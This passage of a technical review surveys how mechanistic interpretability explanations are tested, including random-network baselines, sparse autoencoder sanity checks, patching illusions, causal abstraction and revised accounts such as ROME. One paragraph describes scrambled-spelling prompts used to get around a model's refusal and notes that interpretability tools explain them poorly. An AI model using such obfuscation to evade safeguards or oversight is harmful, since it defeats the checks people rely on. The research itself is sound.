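The scores also omit anything that the method takes as given. Because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed, their graphs don't explain why a model attended to one word and not another. In one of their examples, a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph attributes the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model found it by attending to the word that had followed "Aunt" before. No error node marks this gap, so a graph can have a high completeness score and still leave out the most important step.

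Even where the features match the activations, they may interact differently from the model's own parts. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), and the differences grew from layer to layer. The graphs are therefore better evidence about individual steps than about long chains of steps.

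### When a remainder refutes an explanation

Unexplained behaviour or activations refute an explanation that rules them out. For example, the claim that a circuit reproduces at least 90% of a model's errors is false if the circuit reproduces only 15%. The unexplained part should also remain under a different ablation method, since otherwise the first method may have created it.

Excluding inputs legitimately limits an explanation's scope only if researchers can describe those inputs without first checking whether the explanation works on them. For example, they can exclude sentences in which both names occur twice, because anyone can recognise such a sentence. Excluding sentences that the circuit gets wrong isn't legitimate, because any explanation would be perfect on what was left. Excluding sentences that the model gets wrong is an intermediate case, because these sentences are well defined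 only after someone has run the model.

In the remaining cases, where something else contributes on inputs that nobody can yet identify, the explanation is incomplete. The same unexplained remainder can lead to different verdicts on different claims.

| Remainder | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Other heads take over after a knockout | The name movers write the answer in the intact model | No conflict |
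| Other heads take over after a knockout | Removing the name movers would stop the model from answering | False |
| The object being given affects the answer | S-inhibition heads steer the name movers | Incomplete |
| The object being given affects the answer | Only the names and their positions matter | False |
| Error nodes supply a fifth of the input | These features contributed to the output | Incomplete |
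| Error nodes supply a fifth of the input | These features account for the whole output | False |

Each of these verdicts can hold even if the remainder is small on average. If a behaviour occurs on a share *p* of inputs and the explanation misses it completely, average agreement with the model falls by at most *p*. An explanation that misses a behaviour occurring once in 10,000 prompts could still agree with the model 99.99% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would have about a 90% chance of containing no example of that behaviour.

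Training can make this worse for sparse autoencoders. A dictionary holds a limited number of features, and training favours those that reduce the total error most. A feature that appears on one token in 100 and removes 1 unit of squared error each time reduces the average error by 0.01 units per token. One that appears on one token in a million and removes 100 units each time reduces it by only 0.0001. The common feature reduces the average error 100 times as much, so training favours it even if a safety researcher is looking for the rare one.

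Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. In the attribution graph, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write such prompts on purpose, so the unexplained part of the activations may be largest for the prompts that most need explaining.

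Researchers who care about a rare behaviour therefore have to collect examples of it and report the unexplained remainder on those examples separately. Zhang and colleagues did this for the results in their IOI table. From 100,000 prompts, they kept all 884 that the model got wrong and a sample of 10,000 that it got right.

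## Tests that too many explanations pass

An explanation can leave little unexplained and still have weak support if a wrong explanation would have passed the same tests. Researchers check for this by applying a method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, to see whether the method still produces an explanation. They also count how many different explanations of one trained network pass the same test.

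### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to track the emotional situations. The analysis tested each of the many small volumes in the scan without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing, about 500 will pass.

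*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. The paper's example uses a copy of BERT, an early Google language model, with random weights. Several patterns of activation in this copy correlated with whether a film review was positive, but the correlations were weak, and the usual correction for multiple tests should remove them.

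Results from probes, which learn to read a property from activations, are harder to dismiss. A probe on the random BERT told positive reviews from negative ones better than chance, probably because random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them. The probe can still learn which scrambled words go with negative reviews, so its success would reflect the reviews and not anything BERT learned.

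The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with random copies of it. If *n* of *B* random copies score at least as high as the trained network, then

*p* = (1 + *n*) / (*B* + 1).

With 100 copies, *p* is about 0.01 if none match the trained network and about 0.08 if seven do, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe.

| Property | Model | Result against 100 random copies |
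|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | The final layers are significantly better |

Every layer of BERT had looked good at judging reviews when compared with random guessing. The comparison with random networks shows that the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that BERT works out the sentiment of a review in a particular layer. BERT may still contain the information, and training may have added some of it, since the gap between the trained and random networks grew in the later layers and a larger experiment might confirm it.

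### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
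- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers, which had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that no word looked the same twice

The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read passages on which a feature was active and wrote a label for it. The model then received passages with some tokens highlighted and used the label to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement.

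In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. In the smallest models, the randomised versions did noticeably worse. This fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that such scores distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers. The scores are therefore least informative in the larger models, which researchers most want to explain.

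A defender of autoencoders can reply that a random network still carries structure from its input. Suppose an input *x* is a sum of a few features, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists their strengths and *D* their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which has the same strengths with new directions. An autoencoder that finds a feature for the word "Tuesday" in a random network may therefore have found a real feature of the input that the network passed along. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility, and they don't claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models.

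They also found a measure that does separate the two kinds of network. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

−Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*),

where *p*(*t*) is token *t*'s share of the activity. A feature that is active on one token scores 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens scores 3. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later features are more abstract. In random models it stayed low. The trained features really were different, but a label such as "the word Tuesday" is easy to write and easy to check, so simple features did just as well on the interpretability score.

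### Autoencoders that are partly random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed each feature's direction at random and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder at random, so which inputs activated a feature was largely random too. In a third, they let the directions change during training but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

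| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading properties from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines are only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can get 36% of its squared length from training, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even when the directions are fixed, the encoder can learn when to use them.

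*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gave an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B a random encoder, set so that about as many features were active at once as in the original. This autoencoder scored clearly lower on all six benchmarks in a standard collection. But when the paper shuffled the decoder, so that each feature had another feature's direction, three of the benchmarks gave the same scores as before because they never use the decoder. A good score on those three is therefore no evidence that a feature's direction is right.

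Korznikov and colleagues also found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well whether it finds nearly all of the true features or almost none. They tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three found only 7–9% of the features and the fourth found 43%, in every case mostly the common ones. When all the features were equally common, the fourth type found 99.9% of them, while one of the others found only three, though its reconstruction score was about the same as the others'.

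### The interpretability illusion

Experiments that change activations seem safer than probes and labels, because they test what the network uses. The basic experiment is the interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, copy in an activation from its run on another input, and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. If they think a feature is a direction **v**, they can copy only the part of the activation that lies along **v**:

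*patched activation* = *b* + (*p*ₐ − *p*_b)**v**,

where *a* and *b* are the activations on the two inputs and *p*ₐ and *p*_b are how far each lies along **v**.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that patching a subspace of a network's activations can succeed for the wrong reason (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023). Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between inputs, but no later part of the network uses it. Changing the second would change the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

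Suppose a layer's activation is (2, 0) on input A and (−2, 0) on input B, and the output equals the second number. Both inputs give 0. Copying the whole activation from A to B doesn't change the output, so this layer plays no part in any difference between A and B. The direction **v** = (1, 1)/√2 lies halfway between the two coordinate axes. Copying only the part along **v** turns B's activation into (0, 2), and the output becomes 2. The difference between the inputs came from the first number, which is disconnected from the output, and reached the output through the second, which is dormant on both inputs.

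Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces the output a hypothesis predicts. In an MLP that contributes almost nothing to the circuit, the search found a direction that seemed to carry the position of the names. Patching this direction changed the model's preference between the names by 46.7% in the intended way, while copying the MLP's whole activation changed it by 8% in the opposite way, according to figures that *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) quotes from the original paper.

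Disconnected directions are probably common in MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activity are disconnected. This gives a search many disconnected directions to combine with dormant ones.

### The reply, and a check

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, disputed this interpretation in 2024. They argued that the supposed illusion may come from how Makelov and colleagues evaluated the method, and that it depends on what one means by a cause. They also pointed out that the directions still let researchers predict and control the model's output.

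The example above shows why the word "illusion" is open to dispute. Copying only the part along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, turns B's activation into (0, −2) and lowers the output to −2. The layer can therefore be described as having two directions that both carry the information and whose effects, +2 and −2, normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues agree that this description is mathematically equivalent to theirs, but they find it implausible for real models because nearly every MLP between two communicating parts would need such a perfectly balanced pair.

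Under both descriptions, the layer as a whole has no effect. The claim that this layer passes the information on during an ordinary run would be false, no matter how well the direction steers the model.

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this into a general test. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. For example, effects of +2 and −2 add up to 0. On a set of film reviews, patching one learned direction in the last state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire state.

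Most of this excess came from the standard way of training the direction, which rewards a larger effect without limit. In 14 models, Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of changing the whole input, keeping everything else the same, and most of the excess disappeared. Researchers can easily check for this problem by copying the whole activation and reporting that result next to the learned direction's result.

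Patching a direction can also give a sound result. Makelov and colleagues found a direction for the same position information in the residual stream, and confirmed its role with experiments on the parts of the model that write and read it. Their evidence came from knowing the surrounding circuit as well as from the patch.

### Causal abstraction

The hypotheses so far have concerned single features, but researchers can also test a whole algorithm, using causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. In practice, researchers measure interchange intervention accuracy, or how often the network gives the output the algorithm predicts after an interchange intervention.

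Suppose two networks add three digits, *a*, *b* and *c*. The proposed algorithm first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then outputs *S* + *c*. To test whether the first hidden unit holds *S*, researchers run each network on (1, 2, 3) but replace that unit's value with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6). Under the proposed algorithm, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
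| First hidden unit | *a* + *b* | *a* |
| Second hidden unit | *c* | *b* + *c* |
| Normal output on (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Output after copying the first unit | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

The networks give the same answer to every sum, so testing their normal outputs can't distinguish them, but the intervention can. Over random pairs of inputs, Network 1 matches the prediction 100% of the time. Network 2 matches it only when both inputs have the same *b*, which happens 10% of the time.

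Take a third network, which stores the digits as a single number, 100*a* + 10*b* + *c*, and later reads them off and adds them. Its hidden unit holds 123 for (1, 2, 3). No unit holds *a* + *b*, but a complicated enough map can still compute it from the hidden unit and change it. The map reads the digits of 123, adds the first two to get *S* = 3, replaces this with 9, and writes back a number whose first two digits add up to 9, such as 453. The network outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as predicted.

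The same trick works for a rival algorithm that adds *b* and *c* first. Both algorithms get a perfect score, although they give different accounts of which sum the network computes first. In each case the map does the first addition, but the experiment counts it as part of the network's computation.

### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem has five assumptions:

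1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
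5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network for every intervention that copies values from other inputs. The map must be reversible and treat each layer separately, but it can be as complicated as necessary. Much as in the example, each activation belongs to only one input, so a map can identify the input and compute the value of the algorithm's variable. After the swap, it can write back an activation that leads to the predicted output.

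The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples or that a map found this way would work on new inputs.

Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained maps in practice. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are of the same kind, both equal or both unequal. With their most complicated map, they reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on small networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. On the IOI task, where the proposed algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, they reached 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tried.

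These experiments go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. A random network doesn't solve it, so the map must have supplied the ability to solve the task as well as the variable the network lacked.

Two other results suggest that this problem has limits. When the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, the maps for IOI failed, which suggests that they had memorised names. In the matching task, none of the maps could align the networks with an algorithm that first copies one of the items, and accuracy stayed at about 50%. Sutter and colleagues think this happened because their maps weren't powerful enough. The maps that researchers can train are weaker than the ones in the theorem, but they are still powerful enough to align a network with an algorithm it doesn't use.

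### Counting the rivals

Rival explanations can also arise without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers tried both of the field's usual strategies.

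Some researchers look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed the ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that agreed with the activations at every step. They found an average of 536 labelings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

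Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match one or the other to the neurons with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had only one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had fewer spare neurons, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

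These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. Suppose a neuron has two inputs and its activation is the number that are true. The neuron computes OR if a researcher treats an activation of 1 or 2 as true, and AND if only 2 counts as true. Both labels can lead to a consistent account of the network, and the search would count them separately. But the neuron is counting its true inputs, so each label is partly right. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, even though a network could contain both copies.

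Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so it is unclear how far these results apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

In language models, researchers can instead repeat a search and check whether it returns the same circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) did this in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* with EAP-IG, one of the gradient-based methods described earlier. They distinguish three kinds of variation, which have quite different consequences.

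The circuit a method finds can change when researchers draw new prompts from the same source. To measure this, Wu and colleagues divided the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33. The team also designed a new way to score connections, which adds up each connection's effect as the input gradually changes. Circuits found this way agreed with each other at least as well as those from the existing method EAP-IG, and often better. This variation is ordinary measurement error, which better methods can reduce.

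The circuit can also change when researchers reword the task, and a better method doesn't prevent this. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement in various sentence templates and found a circuit for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections across groups. Circuits for IOI and the Greater-Than task also depended on the template.

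The model may handle different sentences in different ways, so the circuits need not be competing explanations. Each could be correct for its own template, and the mistake would then be to call any of them "the circuit for subject-verb agreement". Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

Finally, a circuit that is faithful on average can have terrible scores on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues think this is mostly harmless. They measure unfaithfulness as

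|1 − *Q*_circuit / *Q*_model|,

where *Q* is how much the answer shifts when the prompt changes. If the model's answer shifts by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.88, unfaithfulness is 0.1. If the shifts are 0.02 and 0.10, it is 4. The circuit is off by 0.08 both times, but dividing by a small number makes the second case look like a disaster.

### From many explanations to failure

Critics can use these results to argue that mechanistic explanations fail even when they pass every test. Set out in steps, the argument is:

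1. A mechanistic explanation claims to describe how a network actually produces a behaviour.
2. Researchers accept such explanations because they pass certain tests.
3. For some networks, many explanations pass those tests equally well.
4. These explanations contradict each other, so at most one of them is true.
5. Nothing else favours one of them over the others.
6. Therefore, researchers have no good reason to believe any one of them.

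The conclusion follows. If 100 explanations contradict each other and the evidence favours none of them, each has at most a 1% chance of being true. But the conclusion is about what researchers can justifiably believe. The network may still have a mechanism, and one of the 100 explanations may be true. Researchers may also have good reason to believe whatever all 100 have in common, such as that a certain neuron matters.

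Méloux and colleagues have shown that many explanations can pass the same tests in very small networks. The evidence for language models is more indirect, mostly unstable searches and maps that also succeed on random networks. Only some of the explanations contradict each other, as the counting neuron shows. The claim that nothing else favours one explanation is the easiest to attack, because researchers can inspect and change every part of a network but rarely run all the tests they could.

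### Restricting the maps

The obvious response to the theorem is to forbid complicated maps. Most researchers already use linear maps because they assume that networks store features as directions. This restriction worked fairly well in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. Linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy on IOI only for a fully trained model, and during training their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own.

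The restriction to linear maps is hard to justify. A linear map will miss any features that a network stores non-linearly, and there is evidence that some networks store features this way. One language model, for example, places the days of the week around a circle. But allowing more complicated maps lets too many explanations pass again. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, and they recommend deciding case by case.

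Researchers can rule out the worst maps by experiment. A map that works on random networks, or that fails on new names, is performing computation that the network should perform. But even with the simplest maps, many rival explanations remain. Makelov and colleagues' misleading directions were linear, and Méloux and colleagues' 159 matches used only sets of neurons and ranges of their activations.

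### Settling for prediction and control

Another response is to give up the claim that an explanation describes the one true mechanism. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the network, so several can be good at once. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues relied partly on this view in their 2024 reply. Méloux and colleagues treat it as a reasonable option, noting that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but give the same predictions.

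The comparison with physics works only if the rival explanations agree on every prediction that matters. Explanations of networks often agree on the inputs that researchers tested and disagree elsewhere. In the digit example, the two algorithms predict the same normal outputs but different effects from changing a hidden unit, so anyone who wants to edit the network needs to know which is right.

The pragmatic view lowers the standard less than it seems to. A direction that works through a dormant pathway is good enough for steering a model, but it leads to the wrong prediction about what copying the whole layer would do. Anyone who defends an explanation as useful has to specify the use and test the explanation on new inputs and against a random control, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out.

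### Levels and equivalence

Two explanations can also differ without conflicting if they describe a network at different levels. "It adds the numbers" and "it adds the units and then carries the ten" can both be true. Méloux and colleagues anticipated this and compared only explanations of the same behaviour, in the same terms. For example, an explanation that uses an OR gate followed by an AND gate is at the same level as one that uses different gates. Differences in level therefore don't explain why there are as many as 45,500 explanations, though some of them may still be partial descriptions of one mechanism.

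A definition of when two explanations are the same would help. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. Its algorithm compares two models' internal representations to estimate whether they share an interpretation, without requiring anyone to state what that interpretation is.

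A definition of equivalence like this could reduce the number of competing explanations by merging duplicates, while still separating explanations that really differ. A network that adds three digits by adding *a* and *b* first can have a unit that holds *a* + *b* and none that holds *b* + *c*. Its implementation therefore differs from one that adds *b* and *c* first, and the two should count as different explanations. Researchers can use equivalence to count the rival explanations, but they need further evidence to choose between them.

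### Asking more of the network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a small example to show how more evidence can settle the matter. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B. It outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher considers three circuits and, for each one, sets any unit outside it to 0.

| Circuit | Correct on normal inputs? | Correct when someone sets A to 1? | Correct when someone sets B to 1? |
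|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | Yes | No |
| B only | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful on normal inputs. Preferring small circuits makes the problem worse, because it rules out the only complete circuit and leaves the other two tied. Setting each unit by hand breaks the tie. If the input is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B still outputs 0.

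Adding tests can shrink the set of explanations with a perfect score but never enlarge it. Wang and colleagues did this with altered IOI prompts that separated the name signal from the position signal. In a large model, it is hard to know which tests to add, because a backup route may become active only in certain contexts. When several explanations survive, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one.

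## Explanations that were overturned or revised

Researchers have corrected several of the field's best-known explanations, mostly for reasons other than low faithfulness scores. In the four cases below, the corrections came from rival explanations, differently built networks, a failed practical use and better tools. These corrections changed the account of what the network was doing, or how widely that account was thought to apply, but most of the original measurements still stand.

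### Two ways to add on a clock

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 5 + 9 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. According to the paper, the network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles using trigonometry and gets the answer from their sum.

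On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. The network would store the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (−0.87, 0.5) for 5 and (0, −1) for 9, and combine them using

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.

The result is (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. Each candidate answer *c* then gets the score cos(30° × (*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other hour.

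With 113 numbers on one dial, the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than its neighbour. The network widens this gap by using five dials and multiplying the angles on them by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 respectively. On the 35 dial, the right answer's neighbour scores −0.37, but the number 42 places away scores 0.998. That number scores only 0.29 on the 14 dial. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five dials, so it has the highest total.

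Nanda and colleagues found waves at these five frequencies in the network's weights, and a formula built from five cosines at those frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing the five frequencies from the output ruined the network's performance, while removing everything else improved it.

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues described a second algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They called the first algorithm the Clock and the second the Pizza. The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding the angles. For 5 and 9, the average is (−0.43, −0.25), which is at an angle of 210°. Doubling that gives 420°, or 60° after a full turn, so the answer is again 2. The midpoints of pairs with the same sum lie on the same line through the centre, and these lines cut the circle into slices.

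The midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart, which weakens the signal. The Pizza's score is

|cos(30° × (*a* − *b*) / 2)| × cos(30° × (*a* + *b* − *c*)).

| Pair | Hours apart | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 5 and 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm can't add 4 and 10 on a 12-hour dial, because they are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is an odd prime such as 113, and two that are nearly opposite on one dial are usually not opposite on the others.

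The table suggests a way to test which algorithm a network uses. The right answer's score should depend on how far apart the inputs are if the network uses the Pizza, but not if it uses the Clock. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza's pattern in a transformer whose attention weights were held constant, and the Clock's in one with ordinary attention. This makes sense because the Clock has to multiply numbers from different positions. Ordinary attention can help with that, while constant attention can only add them. Other networks used several algorithms in parallel.

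The Clock still explains some networks that learn modular addition, but not all of them. The new experiments also showed that some of the evidence for it was weaker than it had seemed. Both algorithms arrange numbers in circles and produce wave-shaped scores, so finding these patterns in a network is not evidence for one over the other.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as different algorithms may depend on the level of detail at which they are described. In 2025, McCracken and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of one procedure, which combines several rough clues about a number until only one candidate fits. This is compatible with the two being different at a more detailed level, where their scores in the table differ.

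### Multiplying shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The six ways to reorder three cards also form a group, since doing one reordering after another always gives one of the six. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, also from 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks on several groups, including the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, to test whether the trigonometric explanation extends to groups in general.

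Their answer was that the network assigns each operation a matrix, chosen so that combining two operations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation and write it ρ. The network multiplies the matrices of the two inputs *a* and *b*, then gives each candidate answer *c* the score

tr(ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*)⁻¹),

where tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the procedure reduces to the Clock. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starts all drew on the same family of representations, though they didn't all pick the same ones.

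Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. In their account, neurons sort the operations into classes called cosets. For example, the two card shuffles that move card 1 to place 3 form one coset. If the first shuffle moves card 1 to place 2, and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 3, then the combined shuffle must be in that coset. A few facts like this leave only one possible answer.

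Two teams could easily disagree about this because both explanations can give the same scores. Suppose the first shuffle swaps places 1 and 2, and the second swaps places 2 and 3. Together they move card 1 to place 3, card 2 to place 1 and card 3 to place 2. With the simplest choice of matrices, which just record where each card goes, the formula above counts how many cards a candidate puts in the right place. Counting the coset clues that the candidate satisfies gives the same number. The right answer scores 3, each of the three simple swaps scores 1, and the other two shuffles score 0.

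Scores that follow the matrix formula are therefore no evidence that the network multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues thought that a network working with cosets would also produce much of the earlier evidence. The accounts differ on what individual neurons do, so the dispute had to be about that.

In 2024, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to reconcile the coset and representation explanations in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They found that the weights contain small sets of vectors, and that the representation's matrices map each vector to one in the same set. The operations that send a given vector to the same destination form a coset. Researchers can therefore describe a neuron built from these vectors in terms of either cosets or representations.

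They also checked the combined account more strictly than either of the earlier ones, by turning it into a mathematical proof of how accurate a network must be. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on rearrangements of five objects. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, the missing guarantee could mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the proof is too loose.

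The idea that the network multiplies two matrices was replaced, but representations remained part of the explanation. The coset account was more incomplete than false. A rival explanation did the most to settle the matter. It showed why each of the others had seemed right, and it also supported a prediction that they couldn't.

### Where a model keeps its facts

In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues published *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which is about where a language model keeps a fact such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle". They introduced a method called causal tracing:

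1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle", so that the probability falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its original value, and see how much of the probability comes back.

Averaged over about a thousand facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation recovered up to 8.7 points, with the largest recovery at layer 15, at the last token of the subject. The MLPs there mattered much more than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts. They then built ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such MLP, and used it to make the model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome.

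The success of the edits seemed to confirm that tracing shows where a fact is stored. If it does, editing should work best in the layers where tracing has the largest effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, by tracing facts, editing the same facts at different layers, and comparing the results fact by fact. The choice of layer accounted for about 95% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results explained almost no further variation.

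An edit can override a fact in a layer that doesn't store it. Suppose three layers add 1, 5 and 1 to Seattle's lead over Paris, for a total of 7. Tracing correctly identifies the second layer as the most important. But because every layer writes to the same residual stream, an edit that makes any one of the three add 8 to the score for Paris will change the answer to Paris.

Hase and colleagues looked for a kind of editing that tracing might predict better. Tracing did best when the edited model had to give the original answer despite noise on the subject, which is nearly what tracing measures. Even then, the tracing result explained only about 3% more of the variation than the layer did.

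The tracing measurements still hold, and Hase and colleagues didn't claim otherwise. Restoring those activations does bring the answer back. The mistake was to infer that, because an activation carries the fact during a run, it is the best place to change the fact. ROME's success had never been good evidence for that inference, since editing many other layers would have succeeded too.

More recent work on neurons also makes it seem unlikely that a model stores a fact in one place. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

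### The car in the dog neurons

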